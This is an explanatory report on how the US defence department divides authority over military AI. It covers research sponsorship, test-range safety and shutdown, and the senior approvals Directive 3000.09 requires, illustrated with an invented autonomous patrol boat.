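# Who decides on military AI: research, deployment, data, rules and emergency shutdown, and the role of advisory boards

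## Decision rights, advice and the military chain of command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, plan operations, predict when equipment will need repair and, in some weapons, pick out targets. No single office in a large defence ministry governs all these uses. One office chooses which research to fund, and another runs the test range. Others approve weapons, release the data used to train their software, or send them into operations. Boards and working groups advise these offices. For any military AI system, it therefore helps to know who can approve it, who can block it and who only advises.

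The answers below come mainly from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) publishes more of its rules than most defense ministries do. Under an order from President Trump, the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.

### Rights, approvals and advice

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular choice that others must act on. Being physically able to do something does not give a person the right to decide on it. A technician with the password may be able to shut down a drone's software, but if the unit's rules leave that choice to her commander, he holds the right, even if he does not know how to shut it down.

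An approval is a decision that a proposal needs before it may proceed. If several officials must approve a proposal, each can veto it. For example, under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials must all approve certain weapons before they enter development.

Advice is a recommendation that the decision-maker may lawfully reject. A military lawyer is giving advice if the commander may order a strike despite the lawyer's objection, but has approval authority if the strike cannot go ahead without the lawyer's signature. The lawyer's role is still advisory when the commander has a duty to consult, because the commander must listen to the lawyer but need not agree.

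A body's title is a poor guide to whether it advises or decides. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the creation of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes the order as giving the board authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", so it can make decisions even though its name suggests an advisory committee.

A waiver is permission to skip a requirement that otherwise still applies. If a navy requires two weeks of sea trials for new boats, an admiral who lets one boat sail after a week has granted a waiver, and the next boat still needs two weeks. If the requirement never covered boats under ten metres, those boats are exempt and need no waiver. If the navy cuts the trials to one week for all boats, it has changed the rule. The Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory" requirements, which are the Pentagon's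 own, but not those that Congress has written into law.

Delegation means passing a power to a subordinate while remaining answerable for its use. A fleet commander who lets a ship's captain decide when to launch a drone can take back that authority, and still has to answer for a bad launch. A transfer, by contrast, takes the power away from its original holder. When the secretary of defense assigns an Army battalion to a regional command, the Army's leaders no longer direct its operations.

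### Four steps of a decision

Even a single decision usually passes through several hands. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split it into four steps:

- initiation, in which somebody draws up a proposal;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals will go ahead;
- implementation, the carrying out of what has been chosen;
- monitoring, which means measuring how the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly.

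They call initiation and implementation together "decision management", because the same people usually do both, and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They argue that organisations separate management from control wherever the people who make important decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. The knowledge needed to run a large organisation is spread among many people and is hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let those people propose decisions and carry them out. But they may then serve themselves at the owners' expense, so somebody else has to ratify the decisions and monitor the results. Auditors likewise advise that a clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments. The military equivalent would be a rule that the team building a weapon may not grade the weapon's tests.

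Fama and Jensen analyse only private organisations, and part of their argument does not apply to a defence ministry. They explain the separation by competition, because firms that control their managers badly have higher costs and fail. A defence ministry has no share price, no rival bidder that could take it over and no customers who can leave, so their theory gives no assurance that a military will end up with a sensible division of powers. The four steps remain useful as a description, and they also help distinguish between kinds of board. A board that only advises has none of the powers of the boards that Fama and Jensen describe, which hire, fire and pay the top managers and ratify major decisions.

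### Who decides when the adviser knows more

A superior can have full formal power over a decision without controlling it. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). Who holds real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and both can raise their chances by working harder. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, which is worth on average only a fraction α of *B* to her. She accepts it anyway, because α*B* is better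 than nothing and a blind choice of her own could turn out badly. Her expected payoff, with *g*(*E*) standing for the cost of her own investigation, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers cases where the subordinate has real authority. If a superior knows enough to decide one file in five (*E* = 0.2) and her subordinate knows enough to decide nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), she decides 20% of the files on her own judgement. He effectively decides another 72%, though she could overrule him on any of them. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

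Like an adviser, the subordinate in the model gathers facts and makes a recommendation. For example, an admiral might have to decide whether a drone is safe to arm when only the test team can interpret the test data. If the team sends her a one-page summary that ends with the word "ready", she may lawfully reject it, but she has no information of her own to justify doing so, so in practice the team has decided.

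Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's influence. A superior with too many files investigates each one less, and the less time she has for a decision, the more likely she is to approve it unchecked. Having several superiors can weaken or strengthen the subordinate. If each has a veto and they disagree, a proposal is more likely to fail, but in a more collegial arrangement a clever subordinate may play them off against each other. Closer supervision also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. If their aims differ enough, he may also keep what he knows to himself. Aghion and Tirole's remedy, which they call "delegation", is for the superior to give up the right to overrule him. This goes further than military delegation, in which the commander can take the power back.

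In the basic model, the subordinate's preferred proposal always does the superior some good, so it is rational for her to accept it without checking. That assumption can fail for weapons, since a weapon that fires on the wrong boat does no good. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole address a similar case, in which some proposals would harm the superior and the subordinate can supply evidence that she can verify. She can then refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful ones. An uninformed official therefore has real leverage when her approval depends on test results she can check, and much less when it depends on a briefing.

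Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule recommendations, but they warn that subordinates never make proposals they expect to be refused. If the secretary always accepts a board's advice, the board may be powerful, or it may recommend only what it expects the secretary to accept.

### The American chain of command

The president is commander in chief. Below the president, the secretary of defense, a civilian, has legal authority over the whole Pentagon. A deputy secretary helps run it, and a chart in the National Defense University's *Department of Defense* (2025) shows six under secretaries beneath them. Three of these matter most for AI: the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, which means buying equipment and keeping it working. Under secretaries write policy and approve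 programmes, but they do not command troops.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the department explains how the department divides responsibilities below the secretary. Three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) recruit, train and equip forces. The Navy department includes the Marine Corps, and the Air Force department includes the Space Force. Eleven combatant commands conduct operations. Seven cover regions, such as Central Command for most of the Middle East, and four cover functions, such as cyber operations or transport.

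A warship belongs permanently to the Navy, but once the secretary of defense has assigned it to Central Command, its operational orders go from the president through the secretary to the head of that command. For forces that remain with their service, the chain runs from the secretary to the civilian head of their military department. The service chiefs, who are the top officers of the services, sit with a chairman on the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chairman is the president's principal military adviser and may relay the secretary's orders, but commands no forces.

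Congress clearly defined these lines of authority in 1986, after two operations had gone badly: the attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control, some observers attributed the problems partly to confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

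A 2026 plan would again blur the line between equipping forces and fighting with them. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robotic weapons, which *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) counts as the twelfth combatant command. *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", so it could take over some of the equipping that the services now do. Special Operations Command is a precedent, since it develops weapons as well as using them. But a command that both buys its drones and fights with them holds much of what Fama and Jensen call decision management, so the secretary's staff or Congress would have to check its decisions.

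Congress is outside the chain of command and gives no orders to units. It funds the armed forces, makes rules for them, confirms the secretary and other senior officials, and can create a command or fix by law whom an office reports to. But it sees only part of how the money is spent. The Congressional Research Service found no public means for Congress to track directly what each combatant command spends, because the money usually flows through the military departments.

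The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) guides the Pentagon's policy on data and AI. It also supplies AI software to the whole department, including Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and command. The abbreviation CDAO also stands for the officer who heads the office. In November 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, but rules written earlier still refer to the CDAO.

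The office's recent history shows how a reporting line can affect real authority. From its creation, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the deputy secretary issued a memo placing it under the under secretary for research and engineering and promising to preserve its legal responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the CDAO's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority, while supporters expected it to bring closer links between laboratory and battlefield. The dispute was over how easily the office's head could reach the department's top leaders, not over the office's formal powers.

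Outsiders sometimes cannot learn who holds a post. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November 2026 to confirm who was running the Maven programme, and that the office's website had stopped listing anyone below its top two officials.

### An armed patrol boat

An invented example helps distinguish the decisions involved. The US Navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat to guard the approaches to a harbour in the Middle East. The boat is twelve metres long and carries radar, cameras and a machine gun. A private company writes the software and trains it on recordings of ships and small craft. An operator on shore switches the boat on and marks out an area of sea. The boat can then select and fire on a vessel without further action by the operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

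Before the boat has finished its first year of service, people will have had to make six kinds of decision about it:

- Research: whether to pay for work on the targeting software, and which problems the engineers tackle first. The office that pays for and directs this work is its sponsor.
- The running of the test site: when the boat may go out on the range, whether it carries live ammunition, and who can halt a trial. The organisation that runs the range is the host, and it may have little to do with the sponsor.
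- Fielding and use: whether to place the boat in operational service (fielding), and then whether a commander sends it out on a given night, and under what limits (employment).
- Data: whether the company may have recordings that the Navy or an intelligence agency holds, some of them secret.
- Rule changes: whether to alter a requirement for all such boats, or waive it for this one.
- Shutdown: who can stop the boat if it starts tracking a fishing vessel as an enemy, who can withdraw every boat of the same type, and who can send them out again.

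Decisions about research, deployment, data, rules and emergency shutdown each have their own initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. For research, these four steps may take years and involve several offices. In an emergency shutdown they may take seconds, and the operator who notices the fault may have to approve her own proposal to shut the system down.

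## Who directs AI research, and who controls the laboratory or test range

The engineers who write the patrol boat's targeting software need funding and, later, an area of sea where an armed boat is allowed to operate without a crew. In the American system, one organisation, the sponsor, usually provides the funding, and another, the host, provides the test area. In January 2026 Hegseth gave one official far more say over what the Pentagon's researchers work on, but not command of the laboratories and test ranges where they work.

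### One chief technology officer

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed two memoranda, one on innovation and one on AI. Under the innovation memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's sole chief technology officer (CTO) and sets technical direction for the whole department. Hegseth abolished three committees that had overseen innovation, complaining that "councils proliferate while accountability diffuses". In their place Michael chairs a CTO Action Group, whose other members help him make decisions but cannot bind him by a vote. Hegseth said in a speech that month that Michael would have decision authority and report to him, according to DefenseScoop.

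Six organisations work under Michael's lead:

- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research;
- the CDAO;
- the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology;
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses of existing weapons;
- the Test Resource Management Center, which plans and invests in test facilities;
- the Office of Strategic Capital, which steers private investment towards military technology.

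The CDAO moved under Michael on 14 August 2025 (CDAO, 2025). Michael then had 60 days to deliver an AI strategy and three months to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter (Breaking Defense, 2025), so he had a say in the powers of an office he had just taken over. The Pentagon's main AI office has reported to three different officials since 2018, when its predecessor began under the chief information officer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

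Michael has less control over DIU, because Congress has legislated on it. DIU once reported to the research under secretary, which senior defence officials reportedly thought had "impeded its influence". In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress ordered that DIU's director report to the secretary "without intervening authority". Under the innovation memorandum, Michael supervises DIU's administration, budgets and planning, subject to the director's legal powers. He can therefore question DIU's budget, but the director can still take a disagreement straight to Hegseth. Michael also supervises the Strategic Capabilities Office, subject to powers that the law gives the deputy secretary.

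Even where Michael's authority is undisputed, he is supposed to set priorities and let the organisations choose how to meet them. He influences them mainly through a yearly review in which each of the six must show that it adds to the military's advantage. In GovCIO Media & Research's *‘Godsend’ Memo Streamlines Innovation at War Department*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, called the memorandum "a godsend" that had focused the department. But the memorandum puts Glassman's field under Michael, and the services may see it differently.

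### The limits of his direction

The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own laboratories and weapons programmes. Hegseth left them in charge of turning research into equipment, writing that the programme offices "own the last mile". He gave the services 90 days to brief Michael on how they organise innovation. From the 2028 budget, each official who runs a family of weapons programmes must also set aside money for adding new technology. But these officials answer for their spending to their own service's head of acquisition. Michael can record a shortfall and report it to the deputy secretary. If he wants the patrol boat to use one vision system and the Navy's programme office funds another, someone above them both has to settle it.

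A separate office already has much of that power over drones and other uncrewed systems. Hegseth created the office, called the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, on 29 June 2026, and its head answers to the deputy secretary. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that it covers small drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots, and the AI and swarming software that guides them. It decides whether its programmes advance through development, and it can order the services to move money between programmes and stop any system from reaching the field. The largest programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed fighter aircraft, stay with the services. A twelve-metre patrol boat would probably fall to the new office. Michael might still choose the research problems behind the boat's targeting software,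 but he would not decide whether the boat goes ahead.

The drone office has since moved closer to Hegseth. Owen West, DIU's director, took leave to run it (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). West also heads Project Agincourt, the team setting up the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and in that job he reports directly to the secretary. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. The team wants the command to begin operating by October 2027.

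The White House also sets research priorities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires, followed in August and guides how federally funded research should support national security. Michael has to fit the Pentagon's programme within both documents.

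Congress controls the money, so a project can stall without an appropriation even if Hegseth, his deputy and Michael all support it. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, but planned to get $350 billion of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350B Reconciliation Request* reports that key members of Congress were wavering, and that if the request failed, the Pentagon would have to choose between expensive weapons and cheap autonomous ones. The seven AI projects that Hegseth launched in January also drew on an earlier reconciliation law, the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025.

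### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Hegseth set up these "Pace-Setting Projects" and the Barrier Removal Board in the same order, the Department of War's AI strategy (2026).

| Project | Field | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, down to individual strikes |
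| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-based simulation of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrent postures with pressure that changes as the opponent responds |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial AI models |
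| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

Each project has one programme leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation. Every month the projects have to demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary and Michael. The first demonstration by the product's intended users was due within six months, by 9 July 2026. The CDAO provides common tools and data, and has to make anything it builds for one project available to the whole department.

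The CDAO measures how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. Under the strategy, these measures are the main basis for deciding which projects get more money and which to wind down. Hegseth also gave Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, 30 days to define measures of how fast the projects deploy AI, and told him to report at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

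This arrangement makes it easier to end a project that nobody uses, but usage is a better guide for some projects than for others. Officials can count GenAI.mil's users every day. A drone swarm built for a war with a major power may have no users until that war begins, so somebody has to judge its worth from trials. The measures also favour speed. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and a leader who must choose between another month of tests and holding a demonstration on time will probably choose the demonstration.

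The CDAO supplies the projects' tools, defines the measures and reports the results. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it helps both to implement and to monitor the projects. Michael, who receives the reports, is the CDAO's superior. The deputy secretary is the only recipient outside that reporting line, and he has little time for each project. Hegseth also ordered every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three projects to follow the original seven. The three departments and eleven commands alone would account for at least 42.

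### What a "single accountable leader" controls

Hegseth promised "single accountable leaders", but it is not always clear from the public record who they are. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* reports that when the Pentagon made Kliger its chief data officer, he spoke of "driving pace-setting projects with wartime urgency". GenAI.mil has its own task force lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick.

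Swarm Forge shows how much a project's leader depends on other organisations. On 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the strategy, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four small drones, some packed with plastic explosive, at a column of inflatable tanks. One operator commanded all four. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that special operations forces, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal personnel took part. A private group, the US National Drone Association, helped run the event, and several companies supplied the technology. A Pentagon official did not specify whether the swarm used AI.

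A larger event followed at the same camp from 22 to 26 June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the CDAO chose the companies from 133 submissions. The CDAO's partners included DIU and two special operations commands. Lockheed Martin has since advertised that its swarm software flew there.

As the sponsor in June, the CDAO decided who would take part and set the task, which included swarms of at least four drones that could complete a mission with little help from an operator. Under the terms reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), officials could use AI to help assess the proposals, but people made the final decision. The CDAO also has unusual powers to obtain data from other parts of the Pentagon.

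But the experienced drone crews and the site belonged to other organisations. The site, Camp Blanding, is the main training base of the Florida National Guard, which answers to the state's governor in peacetime. Nathan Ecelbarger, the drone association's president, praised the camp's leaders as partners and said that "restrictions and red tape" prevented such tests at many military installations. He had an interest in easier access, but his complaint is consistent with the formal rules, under which a base commander can decline a visiting project. The project's leader then has to find another base or appeal to the commander's superiors.

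The Swarm Forge leader also does not control what happens after the test, and a swarm could go unused even if the leader met every target. The CDAO wants swarms ready to pass to operational units within 90 days, but a service or command has to adopt them, supply spare parts and train the crews. Three days after the June event ended, Hegseth gave the new drone office authority over swarming software, including the power to keep a system out of the field.

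These leaders can fairly be called "accountable", since they have to explain their results every month, but "single" overstates their role in the structure. The arrangement gives them regular access to the deputy secretary, who can give orders to the services, and to Michael, whose Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the Pentagon's rules. Their influence depends on those two officials staying interested.

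### What the sponsor and the host each control

A sponsor decides which problem the researchers work on, how much they may spend and whether to accept the result. A host laboratory or test range decides who may enter, which safety rules apply, which of its staff will help and how they store the equipment. Either can stop the work, the sponsor by cutting off the money and the host by refusing access.

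DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so it relies on other organisations to host its research. From December 2022, its programme on AI in air combat tested software in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA directed the research and decided what the AI should learn, but the school operated the aircraft and DARPA could not fly it without the school's consent. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with a switch that disconnected the AI. DARPA reported in 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights and fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

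The host may also supply much of the labour. An Ohio Air National Guard wing provided the facilities, support and manpower when an Air Force development office evaluated prototype control stations for uncrewed fighter aircraft, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF Completes Key Prototype Evaluations for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Command and Control*. The wing's commander can reassign those people if the wing needs them for its own duties.

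Federally funded research and development centres differ in that private organisations run them. Michael's office sponsors the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, which Carnegie Mellon University runs. The institute studies, among other things, how to build dependable AI software. Such centres do long-term work for the government and may see sensitive data that ordinary contractors may not. In return, they accept restrictions, including a ban on competing with companies for most government work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, requires a written sponsoring agreement that lasts no more than five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre.

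At such a centre the sponsor approves the programme of work, but the university employs the researchers, and no Pentagon official can hire or dismiss them. A programme manager cannot change the contract by telling them to do something else, because only a contracting officer can commit the government to new terms. The government normally owns expensive equipment that the centre buys with government money, but the centre keeps it and must look after it.

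A military organisation that works on another's base is a tenant. Instruction 4000.19, the Pentagon's rule on support agreements, calls the tenant the receiver and its host the supplier. The receiver's leaders have to judge that the arrangement serves the government's interest, and the supplier's leaders that they can help without endangering their own mission, which gives them a lawful reason to refuse. The signed agreement lists the services and says who pays for them. The tenant takes orders about its research from its own superiors, while the base commander controls the gates, the fire service and the storage of explosives.

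The Air Force's 2019 agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to set up an AI Accelerator is an example of this division. The Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on at least ten research projects and sent its own personnel to join the teams. MIT provided the faculty, the students and a building in Cambridge. The Air Force could propose problems, but MIT does not allow classified research on its campus, so researchers had to do any work that needed secret data elsewhere. MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate federally funded centre beside Hanscom Air Force Base. The deal was a cooperative agreement, a type of award for joint work in which the recipient usually owns the equipment it buys, subject to conditions. Under a typical contract for a federally funded centre, the government would own that equipment.

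### Stopping a trial on the range

The host has the most power on a test range, because a mistake there can kill people who have nothing to do with the trial. The services run the Pentagon's major ranges. In June 2026, for instance, a test wing at Edwards hosted trials of small drones with a unit of the Defense Contract Management Agency, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2*. Pentagon customers generally pay the direct costs of their own trials, while the service covers the overhead, but paying does not give customers authority over the range's safety staff. Michael's Test Resource Management Center can invest in better instruments for a range and review its budget, but it does not command the range.

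The range commander decides how much risk to accept, and a range safety officer enforces that decision during the trial. Both use common risk criteria from the Range Commanders Council, through which the ranges agree on technical standards. These criteria normally limit expected casualties (serious injuries or deaths) among the general public to one per 10,000 trials.

Suppose a test drone has a 2% chance of straying into a village, where it would injure half a person on average. The expected number of casualties is

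0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or one per hundred trials, which is 100 times the limit. Now add a device that brings the drone down before it leaves the range and fails once in a thousand attempts:

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00001.

That is a tenth of the limit, so the trial can go ahead.

This device is a flight termination system. Before the trial, the safety staff work out how far the vehicle could travel after something goes wrong, and draw a line at least that far inside the boundary of the cleared area. If the officer and the equipment need five seconds to react, a drone flying at 40 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time. If it then travels another 300 metres downrange as it falls, the line has to be at least 500 metres inside the boundary. The safety officer follows the drone on tracking equipment that does not rely solely on data from the drone. If the drone crosses the line, she sends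 a coded radio command. A receiver on board then cuts the engine, forces the drone into a dive or sets off a small explosive charge. Many systems also activate automatically if they lose the signal.

The receiver should have its own power supply, and the command should bypass the drone's navigation software, which may be what has failed. This matters especially for AI, because engineers cannot list every way a trained model might go wrong. The standards call for a reliability of 99.9%, shown with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, so engineers rely on duplicate parts and testing each component. Very small drones often cannot carry such a system. A range may instead keep people further away or limit the drones' batteries so that they cannot reach anybody.

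The patrol boat needs two shutdown commands, one for its engine and one for its gun. At 15 metres a second, the boat travels 60 metres during a four-second reaction time and then drifts another 90, so it needs a margin of 150 metres. But a heavy machine gun can fire a bullet more than six kilometres, so a boat well inside the boundary may still endanger a ship outside it. The safety officer therefore has to watch where the gun points as well as where the boat is.

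Suppose the boat swings its gun towards the edge of the range. The programme manager believes the software is about to correct itself and asks for ten more seconds, because a recovery would be valuable data. The safety officer can still stop the trial, under rules written beforehand so that nobody has to argue about them during it. The programme manager can also end the trial early, but he cannot overrule the safety officer's decision to stop it.

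If the programme manager thinks the limits are too strict, he has to raise this with the range commander beforehand. The commander can accept a higher risk but is then accountable for it. The programme manager can also appeal to more senior officers, who may press the commander to agree, particularly if the monthly report to the deputy secretary is due. The safety officer is protected from such arguments because they take hours and she can act within seconds.

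The rule is simpler on ranges where troops fire live weapons. The Army's range safety regulation lets anyone who sees a dangerous situation call a ceasefire, including the most junior soldier present, but the people in charge must clear firing to resume. Commanders can also stop a weapon during operations, but a shutdown then may leave troops undefended, so the power to order one is more restricted.

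A safety officer judges only whether a trial is dangerous, so the Pentagon may learn little about a weapon from a safe trial. An independent Pentagon testing office judges whether weapons work well enough to buy, but Hegseth cut its civilian jobs from 126 to 30 in 2025. Scanlon reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the testing office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

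### The planned AI test range

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power. The plan "should include" a test range devoted to AI, if Congress provides the money. The president's science adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the federal budget, had 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up the plan. They had to coordinate it with Hegseth and the energy secretary, as well as the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency.

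As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the plan, and no site, budget or operator for the range seems to be public. The officials may still have met their deadline, since the memorandum required them to write a plan but not to publish it. There is no public sign that anyone has begun to build the range.

It is also unclear what kind of place the range would be. The request comes in a passage about secure computing centres, which suggests a facility for testing software at least as much as an area of land or sea. The agencies would need to agree on how to test, and another part of the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods. The choice of host would affect who could use the range. The Energy Department has large computers and long experience of running secret laboratories, while the armed services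 have the ranges, weapons and safety officers. If the range were on an Energy Department site, the Pentagon would be using another department's facility, and the Navy might still have to fire its patrol boat's gun elsewhere.

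## Who approves an autonomous weapon for development and fielding

The Navy could pay for the patrol boat's software and test it on a range before anyone had decided that American forces should own such a boat. Because the boat chooses its own targets, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 requires this review. Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the latest public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

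In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules are the ones to go by. The Pentagon may have finished a rewrite without publishing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must by law tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice does not go to the public.

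### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief inside and outside the Pentagon that it does. The 2023 text also does not require a person to approve every shot, though this is commonly believed too. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the 2023 update, had already complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials kept citing a requirement that does not exist.

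Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the appropriate level varies from one weapon to another. For the patrol boat, the judgement might be an officer's decision to switch it on for six hours on a particular night, in a particular stretch of water.

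Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator may send a semi-autonomous missile against a particular flotilla of enemy boats, but "any fast attack craft" is a type of target, not a specific group.

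The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand or unarmed vehicles, among other things. If the Navy took the machine gun off the patrol boat and left only the radar and cameras, the directive would no longer apply to the boat.

### The two approvals

The organisation that wants the weapon requests the senior review. The directive assigns this task to the heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies. It does not include the other combatant commands, so the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would probably need an amendment to the directive before it could submit its own weapons. For the patrol boat, the secretary of the Navy would send the request to the under secretary for policy, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles it.

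Before formal development, the boat needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place on the panel. Any of the three reviewers can veto the boat at either stage. Michael, as research under secretary, can therefore stop it from entering development but has no vote on fielding it. The vice chairman is the only military officer among the reviewers. He commands no forces but can block a weapon even if every admiral in the Navy wants it.

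In the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin engineering a product. In others, it starts after a preliminary design review. Until then, a team can do research and build early prototypes without senior approval. By the time the three officials first review the boat, the Navy may have spent several years and a good deal of money on it, which makes it harder to refuse.

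The reviewers have to verify seven points each time. At the first review they mostly examine designs and plans, and at the second they look for evidence that these worked.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, tactics and training allow this, within the law of war and the rules of engagement |
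| Time and place | The weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and the planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes failures, tampering and hacking less likely and less harmful | The protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause a failure |
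| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training, and controls they can readily understand |
| AI policy | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its responsible-AI plan | The weapon's use will be consistent with both |
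| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The second review does not list the time limits and the risk to bystanders as separate items again, but they still matter because a general rule elsewhere in the directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its limits.

The directive sets no figure for how often a weapon may be wrong, whereas the test range had a fixed casualty limit. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it leaves the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. If the patrol boat picks the right target in all of 300 realistic trials, the Navy can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a boat that erred 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes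 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The three officials decide whether 1% is good enough for a busy harbour.

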